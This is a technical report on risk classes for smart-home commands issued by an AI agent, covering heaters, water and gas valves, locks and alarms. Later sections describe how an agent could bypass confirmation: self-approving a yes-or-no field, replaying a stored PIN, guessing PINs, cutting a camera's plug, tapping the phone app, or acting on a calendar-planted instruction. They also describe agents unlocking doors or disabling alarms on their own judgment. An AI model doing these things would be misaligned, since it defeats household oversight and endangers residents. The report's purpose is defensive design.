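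METI's guidelines cover appliances whose maker decides how the whole product works, including how it communicates. No single maker decides this for a heater connected to a separately bought smart plug. The heater's maker expected a person to switch it on by hand, and the plug's maker did not know what the plug would power.

The consultants rate an electric heater on a remotely controlled power strip as exceptionally risky. They give it a frequency score of 15 and a severity score of 4 for a fire, which produces a risk level of 60 on a scale that ordinarily ends at 50. A warning in the manual would reduce the level only to 56. They based the 15 on how often people ignore instructions about well-known dangers, not on how often such heaters catch fire. In the same list, they also score the combination as simple carelessness, with a frequency of 4, which would give a risk level of 16.

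Both entries assume that an agent may switch the heater on through the plug, and that assumption matters more than the choice between 15 and 4. The consultants use a heater on a remotely controlled strip as their example of a use that instruction manuals forbid. If the heater's own manual forbids it, an agent should not be able to switch the heater on through the plug, even with approval. Google's ban on automations that switch on a heater, mentioned earlier, supports this restriction.

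### When "off" is the dangerous command

Switching off a heater or air conditioner can cause harm when somebody or something depends on it, though most schemes treat off as the safe direction for anything hot. If the agent turns off the heating to save money during a week of hard frost, the pipes may freeze and burst. If it turns off the air conditioner in August, a grandparent in the bedroom may suffer heat stroke. METI says makers must consider harm from stopping an appliance, and it gives heat stroke as an example. It also warns that a lost connection can have the same result, because a person away from home may believe the cooling is on when the command never arrived.

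A minimum temperature solves most of the problem with fixed heating. The agent may lower the thermostat unattended, but not below a level that protects the pipes and the people in the house, and it may not switch the heating off in winter. Leaving the thermostat at a low setting uses hardly any energy in mild weather.

A smart plug allows no such compromise because it can only supply power or cut it. Cutting the power to a lamp is harmless, but cutting it to a fridge spoils food, and possibly medicine, after some hours, and cutting it to an oxygen concentrator can endanger a life within minutes. *CAPSafe*'s low grade for an open fridge door does not apply here, because it assumes ordinary food and a fridge that is still running. The raters in the Tyche study considered "off" high-risk because of such dangers, which is the right rating when the device plugged in is unknown.

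### Why air conditioners in Japan ask for a yes or no

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect devices to Google Assistant, lists the commands that need an additional check. For most of them, such as unlocking a door, the user has to supply a PIN. For commands that change an air conditioner's temperature, the user has to answer yes or no, and the guide requires this only in Japan.

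Google gives no reason for this requirement. The most plausible one is Japanese product-safety practice, though this is an inference. METI recommends "double action" to prevent accidental operation, together with feedback about the result, and a question that repeats the setting provides both. But METI recommends this for remotely operated appliances in general, whereas Google requires the question only for setting an air conditioner's temperature, not for switching it on or off. METI also refers to a 2019 report on remote operation by a Japanese committee on electrical appliances, which may be the more direct origin.

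Users can see the rule in manufacturers' instructions. In a guide to controlling its air conditioners through Google Assistant, Fujitsu General (2024) tells customers to answer yes or no if the assistant asks whether it may carry out an operation. Mitsubishi tells customers to give voice commands only from inside the home where the air conditioner is.

In Google's example, a user says "Set AC mode to heat", and the assistant asks whether to set the heat to 28 degrees. The user never mentioned 28 degrees and might not have known about it without the question. The mode matters as much as the temperature. One of Fujitsu General's sample phrases sets the air conditioner to cool to 28 °C, which is a mild setting for a hot day. Heating to 28 °C on the same day could make a frail person ill.

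A yes-or-no question protects against mistakes but not intruders, since anyone can say yes. Google does not recommend it for security devices. The approval reaches the device as an extra field in a repeated command, so an AI agent that could fill in this field could approve its own command. The platform therefore has to accept the answer only from a person.

### Temperature, duration and what is plugged in

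On physical hazard alone, the evidence supports roughly these classes for the household's heat commands. A home with fixed heating and an air conditioner would need the additional rows.

| Command | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the oven off | Allowed | Nothing likely |
| Lower the temperature of an oven in use | Allowed | Confirm-first if the platform cannot read the current temperature |
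| Cook at 200 °C for 30 minutes | Confirm-first, after someone has checked the oven | Barred if nobody has checked what is inside |
| Preheat with no end time | Barred | Confirm-first with a time limit and a check of the oven |
| Raise the thermostat from 19 °C to 21 °C | Allowed | Confirm-first above a maximum that the household has chosen |
| Switch the heating off | Confirm-first | Allowed if the thermostat keeps a safe minimum |
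| Change an air conditioner's mode or temperature | Allowed within a narrow range | Confirm-first for a change between heating and cooling, or for a large change in temperature |
| Switch on the plug with the portable heater | Barred | Allowed if the plug feeds a lamp instead |
| Switch off the plug with the portable heater | Allowed | Confirm-first if the contents are unknown, barred for medical equipment |

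Temperature matters most for devices that can hold a chosen setting, such as a thermostat. Even an ordinary cooking temperature can melt a plastic tray left in an oven, so a time limit and checking inside help more than a temperature limit. The agent can't set temperature or power through a smart plug, and the risk tier depends almost entirely on what is plugged in.

A time limit works only if the platform applies it to the device rather than to each command. Otherwise, an agent allowed to run the oven for 30 minutes could send the same command nine times in a row and keep the oven on for four and a half hours.

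## Reversibility: water and gas valves

Closing an opened valve returns the device to its earlier state, but it does not undo the effects of having opened it, such as a wet floor under a broken pipe. A reversibility rating has to cover these effects, because almost every device command looks reversible when a designer considers only the device.

*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that can undo household routines. A routine is a list of commands that run in order, such as closing a window and then switching on the air conditioner. If the window jams, an ordinary smart home may switch on the air conditioner anyway. SafeHome either completes every essential command or undoes the ones that have already run and informs the user. The user can mark some commands as optional, so that a broken lamp doesn't stop the front door from locking.

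To undo a command, SafeHome usually sends the opposite one. But sprinklers that have watered the garden for 15 minutes cannot take the water back, and a test alarm has already made its noise. In these cases SafeHome only switches the device off, unless the user has supplied a special undo procedure. Ahsan and colleagues call such commands a "small fraction" of the total. That is fair for device states, but the fraction is larger if effects count:

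| Command | Command that restores the device | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | Switch it off | A little wasted electricity |
| Heat the oven | Switch it off | Burnt food or fire damage |
| Unlock the front door | Lock it | Someone who came in meanwhile |
| Run the garden sprinklers | Close the irrigation valve | A wet lawn and a water bill |
| Open the main water valve | Close it | A wet floor, if a pipe was broken |

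*POLAR* (2026) summarises the formal definition of reversibility in automated planning, the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions. An action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. This depends on what the designer includes in the state. Opening a water valve is reversible if the state includes only the valve's position, but not if it also includes the floor that the water damages. A smart-home platform records valve positions but usually not the condition of floors, so a program that tests reversibility against the platform's records will classify opening the valve as safe.

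### Rate times delay

For damage that builds up steadily, a simple model is enough:

harm = rate of damage × time until someone notices and stops it

Suppose a hose has come loose under the kitchen sink, and the agent opens the valve on that line at 8 a.m., just after everyone has left. Water runs out at 12 litres a minute until somebody gets home at 5 p.m., for a total of 12 × 60 × 9 = 6,480 litres. If the valve closes automatically after ten minutes, the same mistake releases 12 × 10 = 120 litres.

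How long a leak goes unnoticed can matter more than how fast it flows. A leak of a tenth of a litre a minute releases 54 litres in nine hours, but more than 4,000 litres if nobody finds it for a month.

The model is rough. The first hundred litres probably do more damage than the last hundred, which fall on a floor that is already ruined, so the cut-off doesn't reduce the repair bill by a factor of 54. Damage can also continue after the flow stops, for example when damp boards rot. If the water runs from an open tap into a clear drain, the only harm is the cost of the water.

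As with the oven's end time, the cut-off should not depend on a later command from the agent. A timer in the valve works even if the agent crashes or the network drops. Ahsan and colleagues have another reason for treating "run the sprinklers for 15 minutes" as one long command. If "on" and "off" were separate commands, another routine could take over the sprinklers in between.

### Irrigation valves and the main water valve

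An irrigation valve is the easy case because the water goes where it is supposed to go and an extra 15 minutes does little harm. An agent can reasonably open the valve unattended if the command has an end time that the valve itself enforces. Without that limit, a sprinkler line running at 12 litres a minute would use 6,480 litres in nine hours, and some of that might reach a neighbour's cellar. Closing the valve is harmless unless it stays closed through a long dry spell.

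The main water valve is normally open, so an agent rarely has a reason to open it. When the valve is closed, somebody probably closed it on purpose, perhaps because a pipe had burst or a plumber was working. The platform records that the valve is closed but not why. Opening it should therefore be confirm-first, and the person who approves it should know why the valve was closed and be able to look at the pipes. Because the command is rare, requiring confirmation causes the household very little inconvenience.

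A ten-minute cut-off suits a single tap line but not the main valve, which would close during a shower. A limit on how much water can flow without a pause would work better for the main valve.

As with most of the valves and appliances described so far, shutting off the main water valve is usually the safe choice. It stops a leak but leaves a few taps dry, and the agent can reverse it. A designer might therefore let an agent close the valve whenever a leak sensor gets wet.

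### When the line feeds fire sprinklers or a boiler

Homes with fire sprinklers are a serious exception. If the main valve supplies the sprinklers, closing it cuts off their water. NFPA 13D, the US standard for sprinklers in small houses, requires enough water to run one or two sprinklers for at least ten minutes, at up to 40 gallons (about 150 litres) a minute, according to the Home Fire Sprinkler Coalition's *Understanding Home Fire Sprinklers*. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* attributes most sprinkler failures to someone shutting the system off or intervening by hand.

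An automatic cut-off is no safer, because a sprinkler putting out a fire can produce the same flow meter reading as a burst pipe. A device meant to prevent floods may therefore turn off the water during a fire. NFPA 13D addresses this with a warning sign beside the main shutoff valve. The sign, whose wording the City of Keller, Texas, reproduces in its requirements, forbids adding automatic shutoff valves to the sprinkler system unless a fire protection specialist has reviewed the sprinklers.

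The designer therefore needs to know how the pipes run. PNNL, a US national laboratory, distinguishes standalone sprinkler systems, which have their own pipes above ground, from multipurpose systems, whose pipes also supply the taps. Even separate pipes may branch off after the same valve. *Home Fire Sprinklers*, a fire department's advice page, warns that the sprinkler shutoff is usually the valve at the water meter, which also controls the household supply. Some places prohibit standalone systems because someone can shut off the sprinklers while the taps keep running, whereas dry taps would alert the family if a shared valve were closed.

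The rate-times-delay model does not work for a closed sprinkler line, because the harm depends on the chance that a fire starts while the valve is closed. On almost any day, nine hours without sprinklers do no damage, but during a fire the first few minutes may be decisive. Unless the sprinklers branch off before the valve, the agent should not be allowed to close it. A person can still close it by hand if a pipe bursts.

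A boiler is less of a concern, because most modern heating systems circulate the same water in a sealed loop. The radiators stay warm for some time after the main valve closes, although the hot taps stop running. A steam boiler, or an old system that loses water and refills itself, needs the mains supply. It should have a cut-out that stops the burner when the water runs low, but the house then goes cold. In such a home, closing the main valve for longer than a leak requires should be confirm-first.

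### Gas: easy to close, hard to reopen

Suppose the household also had a motorised valve on its gas pipe. Closing it would be the safe direction, but reopening it could be dangerous. If someone was cooking when the valve closed, the flame would have gone out, but the burner might still be turned on. Unlit gas could then flow into the kitchen when the valve reopened.

*Disablement / enablement functionality for smart gas meters* (2010), from Britain's energy ministry, DECC, proposed a remotely controlled valve in every domestic smart gas meter, mainly for prepayment and debt management. Gemserv's *Analysis on disablement/enablement functionality for smart gas meters* (2010), which the ministry had commissioned, found no reason against the valve but insisted that a supplier may only "arm" it remotely, which makes it ready to open. The customer, or someone acting for the customer, must then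 open it after confirming that every appliance is off and no pipe has an open end. Departing tenants sometimes leave open pipes when they take their cookers with them. Gemserv wanted a ban on remote reconnection unless the customer or a qualified engineer was present.

The British technical specification, *SEC Schedule 9*, uses the same two steps. A person gives the "Enable Supply" command at the meter, and it works only if the supply is armed. If the gas then flows faster than a set limit, as it might from an open pipe, the meter shuts the valve again and sounds an alarm.

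So under the British arrangement, a supplier cannot restore gas entirely from a distance. These rules cover suppliers' meters, not motors that households fit to their own pipes, but the danger is the same. As with the portable heater, approval from a phone at the office is not enough. An agent should therefore not be allowed to open a gas valve. At most, it could arm the valve so that someone can check the appliances and then open it by pressing a button beside the valve.

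Closing a gas valve is hard to undo, even though it is the safe direction. In January 2009 a software fault closed the valves in about 2,000 British prepayment meters, and engineers had to make more than one visit per meter on average. OVO Energy, a supplier, says one make of meter shuts off the gas for a couple of seconds on the first of every month as a safety check and sometimes fails to turn it back on, so the customer has to do it. An agent that closed the gas on a false suspicion in winter could leave a family without heating until somebody came home.

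A closed meter valve may also leak a little. Gemserv expected the smart meter valve to meet a standard that allows it to leak up to 5,000 cubic centimetres of gas an hour. The hand-operated emergency valve is allowed less than 15, at a higher test pressure. After closing a smart meter valve, an agent should not report that the gas is safely isolated, and people who smell gas still need to close the emergency valve.

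Judged on reversibility, the valve commands fall roughly into these classes:

| Command | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open an irrigation valve for 15 minutes | Allowed | Confirm-first if there is no end time |
| Close an irrigation valve | Allowed | Nothing likely |
| Open the main water valve | Confirm-first | Barred while a leak sensor is wet |
| Close the main water valve | Allowed | Barred if it supplies fire sprinklers, confirm-first for some boilers |
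| Close a gas valve | Confirm-first | Allowed when a gas alarm is sounding |
| Open a gas valve | Barred | Nothing, since a person has to check the appliances |

### Research on undoing an agent's actions

Most research on undo concerns software. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a plan. Its system lets a language model act before the user checks the result, with two protections against mistakes.

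One protection is the ability to undo an action. For each action, GoEX looks up the reverse in a table and, if there is none, has the model write one. It records whether the reversal worked, so the model should be wrong at most once for each kind of action. With files and databases, GoEX can first test the action and its reverse on a copy, or rely on the database's own ability to cancel a change.

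The other protection, damage confinement, is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. GoEX limits what the model can access, so if a user's request mentions Slack, a messaging service, the model can access the user's Slack account but not their bank account.

Undo works poorly for valves. The table would list "close" as the reverse of "open", and a test would confirm it because the valve returns to its starting position, but closing the valve doesn't reverse water damage. GoEX cannot try the command on a copy of the house, and one mistake may mean replacing a floor. Checking afterwards also adds delay, since a user who reviews the day's actions at five o'clock finds the loose hose after nine hours. Damage confinement works much better for valves, and the ten-minute cut-off is a physical form of it.

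Later work has improved on parts of this, but rollback remains rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) classified 435 works, of which only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

Commands can often be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line run by a language model, proposes that every call to an outside service return an "undo context" stating how long the call can be undone and under what limits. If one call triggers others, the earliest deadline applies to all of them. For a valve above a wooden floor, the deadline might be a minute or two, and an agent that knew this could check the leak sensor before then instead of at the end of the day.

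Systems also differ in what they do when they find no reverse action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each tool call and runs compensating actions if something fails. If it finds none for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. This suits a weather lookup, but in a home it would treat running the sprinklers as having no side effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a better default for devices. The designer classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and a non-compensable action needs explicit authorisation.

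Users also need to know exactly what undo will do. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary software, in which the undo window marks the effects that the system cannot automatically compensate for. A smart-home app could likewise label the button "Close the valve" rather than "Undo", and include a reminder to check the floor.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, provide the most detailed scale, with five classes:

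| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without authorisation |

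The scale puts changes of physical state in R3. That is right for the main water valve, but taken literally it would also make the agent ask before switching on a lamp. The scale has no barred tier, because a person can authorise even an R4 action, so a designer who adopts it has to add a rule barring commands such as opening the gas valve.

Their experiments also show how a perfect undo can do harm. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else then changed another paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. This happened with all four versions of the file. A more cautious procedure, which restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since, preserved the later work. The same can happen with a valve. Suppose an agent closes the main valve by mistake at noon, and at one o'clock a parent finds a leak and is glad the water is off. If the agent notices its mistake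 at two and reopens the valve, it floods the kitchen. Before undoing anything, the platform should check whether somebody now relies on the current state.

### Read-only and destructive labels

MCP lets a toolmaker attach four yes-or-no labels to a tool, but none of them is a reversibility rating. The read-only label shows whether the tool changes anything. For tools that do, the destructive label separates destructive changes from "additive" ones. Another label marks tools that an application can safely call again with the same settings, and the last marks tools that deal with an open-ended outside world. Model Context Protocol gives a tool that deletes files as an example of a destructive one.

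These definitions fit files better than valves. Opening a valve is not read-only, but it deletes and overwrites nothing, so a toolmaker could honestly label the tool non-destructive. Opening an already open valve changes nothing, so the tool also counts as safe to repeat, however long the water has been running. If the tool controls only devices in the home, its maker may also label it closed to the outside world.

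Waghmare and Sufi's procedure for converting a trusted tool's labels into their classes puts a tool in R1 if it changes things but is labelled neither destructive nor open to the outside world. With those labels, the agent may open the main valve and notify the family afterwards. Without any labels, the cautious defaults would put the same tool in R4, the strictest class. Two yes-or-no answers from the tool's maker, neither of them about water, are therefore enough to let the agent open the valve on its own.

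They also compared the labels of 481 tools with their own ratings and found that the two differed for 118. For 61 of these, the difference affected whether the agent would have to ask before running the tool. It would have to ask for 20 tools only under the ratings, and for 41 only under the labels. However, the ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same. The comparison therefore shows that labels and recovery ratings often differ, but not which is right or how often labels would fail for household devices.

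Physical reversibility depends on factors that the four labels can't express, such as the flow rate, the time until someone notices, and whether the pipe also feeds sprinklers. Some of these can change while the tool stays the same. The group working on MCP's labels is considering whether applications should evaluate some of these factors when a tool is called, which would at least let them take a wet leak sensor into account. MCP already lets toolmakers attach extra fields, and a valve's maker could use one to publish a maximum opening time. But an ordinary application will ignore a field it doesn't recognise, so the valve has to enforce the limit itself.

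## Security impact: locks, garage doors and alarms

The harm from a security command depends on what it lets an outsider do next, whereas heat and water do harm directly. An outsider may be able to get in, act unnoticed, or watch the family, for example if the agent turns on a bedroom camera whose video the outsider can see.

Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* treats devices as "sensitive" if they can give someone physical access to the home, as locks can, or share sensitive data. Apps need a certification before they can request access to these devices. Google says a holiday-rental app has a good reason to request access to locks, but a film-streaming app does not. It is harder to judge whether a household agent has a good reason, because its owner may ask it to do almost anything.

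A command may also help an outsider by accident. In an example from *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), a user tells an agent to make the house comfortable. If the agent has access to locks and alarms, it might unlock a door for airflow, or disable an alarm that seems to be getting in the way.

### Google's verification rules

Google's guide to additional checks in Google Assistant, mentioned earlier, has three levels. A command may run without a challenge, after a yes-or-no confirmation, or after a PIN challenge, in which someone has to supply a secret number. Google requires a PIN for these commands:

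| Device | Commands that require a PIN | What an outsider might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Unlock | Entry |
| Door, garage door, gate or window | Open or close | Entry |
| Burglar alarm | Disarm, or cancel a disarm | Acting unnoticed |
| Camera | Switch on or off | Watching, or acting unnoticed |
| Router or other network device | Restart, update the software, or use certain network controls | Acting unnoticed while cameras and alarms are offline |

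The last column is an interpretation, since Google gives only the list. The list distinguishes locking from unlocking and arming from disarming. For locking and arming, Google recommends a yes-or-no question if the device maker wants any check. The entry for doors doesn't distinguish opening from closing, so closing a garage door seems to require a PIN too. Treating both directions of a command alike makes sense for cameras, because either one can help an outsider.

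Oddly, Google recommends only a yes-or-no confirmation for cancelling the arming, which leaves the alarm off, but cancelling a disarm requires a PIN even though it presumably leaves the alarm on.

Google's general policy for developers is broader than the list. It requires verification for any operation that may leave a device non-secure or disabled, and it accepts a PIN, a password or confirmation on a secured phone. The requirement goes back at least to *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* (Klopfenstein, 2021), which announced it for commands that leave a device "in an unprotected state".

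Klopfenstein also announced an exception, which the current policy keeps for devices connected through their maker's cloud service. Once a user has set up verification, the maker may let them turn it off after a clear warning. When a lock company asked whether the PIN was optional, the reply to Tahaiqbal in *Smart Home- Lock/Unlock smart lock* was that verification is compulsory. The company must build it, but customers may still be able to turn it off, in which case unlocking the door no longer needs anyone's approval.

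Makers can also add their own checks. Google's *Enhance and secure your Cloud-to-cloud integrations* shows how to require a spoken confirmation before a washing machine starts. The check can also depend on circumstances. In one of Google's examples, the door opens without a challenge if the owner's electronic key fob is nearby, and otherwise the assistant issues one.

### An unlock request, step by step

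Suppose the household's lock works with Google Assistant, and someone tells a speaker in the hall to unlock the door.

1. The assistant sends the lock maker's server a request with the lock's identification number, the command "LockUnlock" and the setting "lock: false".

2. The server leaves the bolt where it is and returns an error, "challengeNeeded", with the type "pinNeeded".

3. The assistant asks for the security code. When the person has given a number, the assistant sends the same command again, with the number in an extra field.

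4. The server checks the number. If it is wrong, the server returns another error and the assistant asks again. After too many wrong numbers, the server can refuse further attempts, and the assistant sends the person to the maker's app.

5. If the number is right, the server unlocks the door. It reports success, along with the state of the lock and whether it has jammed.

The maker's server, not the assistant, has the PIN and checks it. This also works well for an agent, because no mistake by the language model can skip the check.

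Google's *Smart Home LockUnlock Trait Schema* defines locking and unlocking as a single command with a true-or-false setting. A rule therefore has to depend on the setting, because allowing "LockUnlock" also allows unlocking.

### Ovens, valves and devices under the wrong name

Google's required list is almost entirely about security and includes neither ovens nor valves. Its one non-security item is the yes-or-no question for air conditioners in Japan. For cooking appliances that may get dangerously hot, Google instead asks the maker for a safety certificate. The certificate is evidence that an oven is well built, but it doesn't show whether someone has left a plastic tray inside. The general policy mentions "opening a device that may have a safety concern", which could cover a gas valve, but Google doesn't name valves.

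Google forbids a few other commands, which this report classes as barred. Device makers must not let people control a pool cover from inside the home, presumably because a person indoors cannot see whether anyone is swimming. They also must not let people set passenger vehicles in motion.

The PIN rules depend on the device type recorded by the platform. If an owner wires a garage door opener to a general-purpose smart switch, the platform may treat opening the garage as switching something on, which needs no PIN. Google requires makers to register devices under the right type, and gives a space heater registered as a dimmable light as an example of a violation, but this requirement does not prevent the problem when the owner does the wiring.

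The same gap exists with smart plugs. An agent that needs a PIN to switch off a camera could instead switch off the plug that powers it, or cut power to the router that carries its images. According to its list of supported devices, Google lets owners record what kind of device a plug powers, so that a fan's plug, for example, stays on when someone says "turn off the lights". A platform could use the same record to require a PIN for the camera's plug.

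### Locking and unlocking a door

The spoken PIN protects against people whom the smart speaker can hear but cannot identify. Tedee, a lock maker, gives the example of a caller who leaves a command to unlock the door on an answering machine with the loudspeaker on. In *Matter and Nest Hub*, a thread on the forum of the lock maker Nuki, the worry is a burglar who shouts the command through the window.

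Tedee's customers need no PIN to unlock the door in an app, which is reasonable because the owner has usually unlocked the phone already. An agent, however, may receive requests through an app or another route, or follow an instruction that an attacker has planted. The unlock command looks the same in all these cases, so a platform should not assume that an agent signed in to the owner's account is doing what the owner wants.

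An automatic relock helps less than the automatic cut-off on a water valve, because a burglar waiting outside needs only a few seconds to get in. If nobody is waiting, the relock still prevents one mistaken command from leaving the door unlocked all day. It is off by default on the Nest × Yale Lock, according to Google's instructions.

A person can judge an unlock command much better if they can see who is outside. Google's *Your front door just got a whole lot smarter* advertises checking the doorbell camera and unlocking the door from the same screen, even from across the country. If an agent proposes to let in a courier, the approval prompt should include the doorbell camera's image.

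Locking a door is safer than unlocking it, but it can shut someone out, such as a child who has gone out to the bins. An outside keypad makes this a small problem for anyone who remembers the code, but the lock in Google's advertisement also has a vacation mode that disables the keypad. An agent that may lock the door should still not be able to turn on vacation mode unasked, for example because it has concluded from an empty calendar that the family is away.

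Being locked in is more serious than being locked out. On most front doors, a person inside can still turn the bolt by hand, so remote locking does not block their escape. If the door needs a key or a code to open from the inside, someone may be trapped during a fire, so the agent should not be able to lock it while anyone might be at home.

Having the agent unlock the door whenever the smoke alarm sounds would help firefighters, but it would also let in a burglar who could set off the alarm or fake its signal. The people in the house gain little from this rule if they can turn the bolt by hand from the inside.

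A lock command can fail. The bolt may jam because the door is ajar, and Google's specification includes an error for this. An agent that locks up at night has to read the reply and tell someone if the bolt did not move, because otherwise the family goes to bed believing the door is locked.

### Matter locks that do not require a PIN

Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work with different platforms, does not require locks to use a PIN. In 2024 a lock developer, shun1017, asked on Google's forum how to handle PINs on Google's platform (*Setting Up a PIN Code for Matter Smart Locks*). An expert there replied that users could not remotely unlock a Matter lock through the platform unless the lock was set to require a PIN.

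Google's pages conflict on whether this restriction still applies. The January 2026 version of its list of supported Matter devices repeats the restriction for "all surfaces", which includes the phone app, and adds that unlocking by voice is disabled for all door locks. But Google's instructions for owners of Matter locks say only that "some locks" require a passcode, and explain how to lock or unlock remotely without one. Those steps may be meant for locking only, or Google may have relaxed the rule for some locks. Google also revised the list in October 2026 to cover locks that work with digital keys.

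The claim about voice is better supported. riddix's *Lock*, the documentation for a program that presents Home Assistant's devices as Matter devices, also reports that Google blocks voice unlocking of Matter locks but allows unlocking in the app. A designer who relies on the PIN requirement for remote unlocking should test it on the specific lock being used.

Requiring a PIN may also prevent an agent from locking a door, which is the safe direction. The Matter specification, as shun1017 quotes it, has a single setting that requires the lock to refuse any remote command sent without a PIN. The developer read this as covering both locking and unlocking, but wanted a PIN only for unlocking. If that reading is right, an agent without the PIN cannot lock the door at bedtime when the setting is on. Some platforms, such as Homey, cannot send a PIN to a Matter lock at all, as the owner of a Yale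 lock found in *Yale Matter Lock Not Working*.

The program that riddix describes handles this better. It always accepts a lock command without a PIN and asks for one only to unlock the door.

### Garage doors, gates and windows

An open garage gives an outsider access to tools and bicycles, and often to an inner door that the family seldom locks. An open gate usually gives access only to the garden or drive, but it may also let a small child or a dog out onto the road. A burglar can use an open ground-floor window as easily as a door, although an agent may treat opening it mainly as a way to ventilate the room.

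Closing a garage door improves security, but it also moves a heavy object. The door can come down on a car or a child if its safety sensor fails, and a person who approves the command from the office cannot hear anyone shout. A camera view or a warning sound before the door moves would help more than a PIN, which does nothing to prevent such an accident.

Opening a garage door by voice was confirm-first with Google Assistant but barred with its successor Gemini, which is built on language models. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell recalls opening the garage from a watch while cycling home, which Google Assistant allowed with a PIN. Gemini refused and suggested the Google Home app. A Google community specialist explained that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, and that Google Assistant still supported them.

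ElPell responded by switching the phone and watch back to the older assistant. Barring a command that people use every day will lead some of them to look for another route, which may be less safe. The older assistant still asked for a PIN, so the switch did little harm.

The restriction can also block locking, which is the safe action. Nuki tells its customers that Google Home supports neither locking nor unlocking by voice, and blames the switch to Gemini and a limitation on security actions that need a PIN. Constantin reported that Google also bars outside agents from controlling door locks.

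### Arming, disarming, sounding and silencing

An agent could do four quite different things with the household's two alarms.

Arming a burglar alarm is usually safer than disarming it. The main risk is choosing the wrong mode. Many alarms have one mode for an empty home, which turns on the indoor motion sensors, and another for the night, which lets people walk to the bathroom without triggering the alarm. If the agent picks the first while someone is in the kitchen, the siren goes off and frightens them. After repeated false alarms, the family and neighbours learn to ignore the siren.

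Disarming the alarm removes the protection that remains after a door has been forced or unlocked by mistake, so it should have at least as strict a rule as unlocking. An agent that can do both can let a burglar in without setting off the alarm. If both commands use the same PIN, anyone who learns it can do the same.

Toolmakers sometimes combine these commands in one tool. *High-risk tools in HomeAssistant MCP*, a catalogue from PolicyLayer, a company that makes controls for agents, describes a tool named "alarm_control" that can arm the alarm in three modes, disarm it or trigger it. PolicyLayer rates the whole tool as high-risk. With a single rule for the whole tool, an owner can't let the agent arm the alarm unattended at night without also letting it disarm the alarm.

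Sounding a siren is useful when a sensor has detected a break-in or smoke, and waiting for confirmation would then defeat the purpose. At other times it is a nuisance, and a loud siren close to someone's ear may hurt them. An agent could therefore sound it unattended if a sensor has been triggered, and ask first otherwise. The siren should stop automatically after a set time unless smoke or gas is still present.

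Silencing a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm is the most dangerous of the four. People usually do it because someone has burnt the toast, and that person is in the kitchen, where they can see the cause and press the button on the alarm. A parent at the office who gets a message asking whether to silence the alarm can't see whether there is a fire.

Even someone in the home can't see or smell carbon monoxide. The gas can make people confused, so someone who asks the agent to silence the alarm may already be affected. The agent should leave the alarm sounding and tell them to get out into fresh air.

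Google's policy for apps that control homes through its programming tools likewise prohibits putting users' physical safety at risk, "including algorithmically adjusting" thermostats and smoke or carbon monoxide detectors. Read literally, this would rule out most smart thermostats, so it probably applies only to dangerous adjustments, which clearly include silencing a real alarm. Google also forbids these apps from offering life-safety services that depend on uninterrupted notifications. This is another reason not to rely on a message to somebody's phone while the alarm is sounding.

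An agent can still have some access to smoke alarms. Google's platform supports smoke and carbon monoxide alarms that use Matter. nextpit's *Google Home adds Nest Protect* reports that owners of Google's own smoke alarm can run sound tests and change its settings from the Google Home app. An agent can safely read whether an alarm is sounding or its battery is low. A sound test is also fairly harmless if the family knows about it. Changing the settings is riskier, because it may weaken the alarm or its warnings for months without anyone noticing.

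Judged on security, with the dangers to life described above, the commands fall roughly into these classes:

| Command | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door | Allowed | Barred if people inside could not open it by hand |
| Disable the lock's keypad | Confirm-first | Nothing likely |
| Unlock the front door | Confirm-first, with a PIN | Barred if the agent can obtain the PIN |
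| Open a garage door, gate or ground-floor window | Confirm-first, with a PIN | Barred if the agent can obtain the PIN |
| Close a garage door | Confirm-first | Allowed if reliable sensors stop the door for people and cars |
| Arm the burglar alarm | Allowed | Confirm-first for the empty-home mode if someone may be in |
| Disarm the burglar alarm | Confirm-first, with a PIN | Barred if the agent can obtain the PIN |
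| Switch a camera on or off, or restart the router | Confirm-first | Barred for cameras in bedrooms |
| Sound the siren | Confirm-first | Allowed when a sensor has been triggered |
| Silence a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm | Barred | Nothing, since a person should do it at the alarm |

### When the agent holds the PIN

A PIN makes unlocking a confirm-first command only if a person supplies it each time. In Google's exchange, the server checks whether the PIN is correct, but not where it came from. An agent that has stored the PIN can therefore send the unlock command and answer the challenge without anyone's involvement. Unlocking is then an allowed command, even though the check has worked as designed.

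An agent can end up holding a door PIN even if nobody asked it to store one. If a parent tells it the PIN once to open the door, the number may stay in the conversation history, and an agent with long-term memory may save it because it seems useful. An attacker who plants an instruction in a calendar entry then only has to get the agent to use or reveal the PIN.

Revealing the PIN could be worse. The lock developer shun1017 worried that a lock might be unable to distinguish the PIN for remote commands from the one for the outside keypad. If they are the same, a thief who gets the PIN from the agent can enter it at the door.

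An agent without the PIN might try to guess it. Google Home's passcodes have four to eight digits. There are 10,000 four-digit numbers, so at one guess per second an agent could try them all in under three hours. With eight digits it would need more than three years. If the server stops after five attempts, the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN is 1 in 2,000. Google provides an error message for too many attempts but lets the device maker set the limit. With a strict limit, though, an agent that keeps retrying an old PIN could stop the family from unlocking the door remotely.

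With Google's one-tap unlock, the owner's phone stores the lock's PIN and sends it when the owner taps the screen. The tap shows that a person wants the door open, as long as only people can tap. Some AI agents can operate a phone's screen, and if one of them can open the Google Home app, the tap could come from the agent instead.

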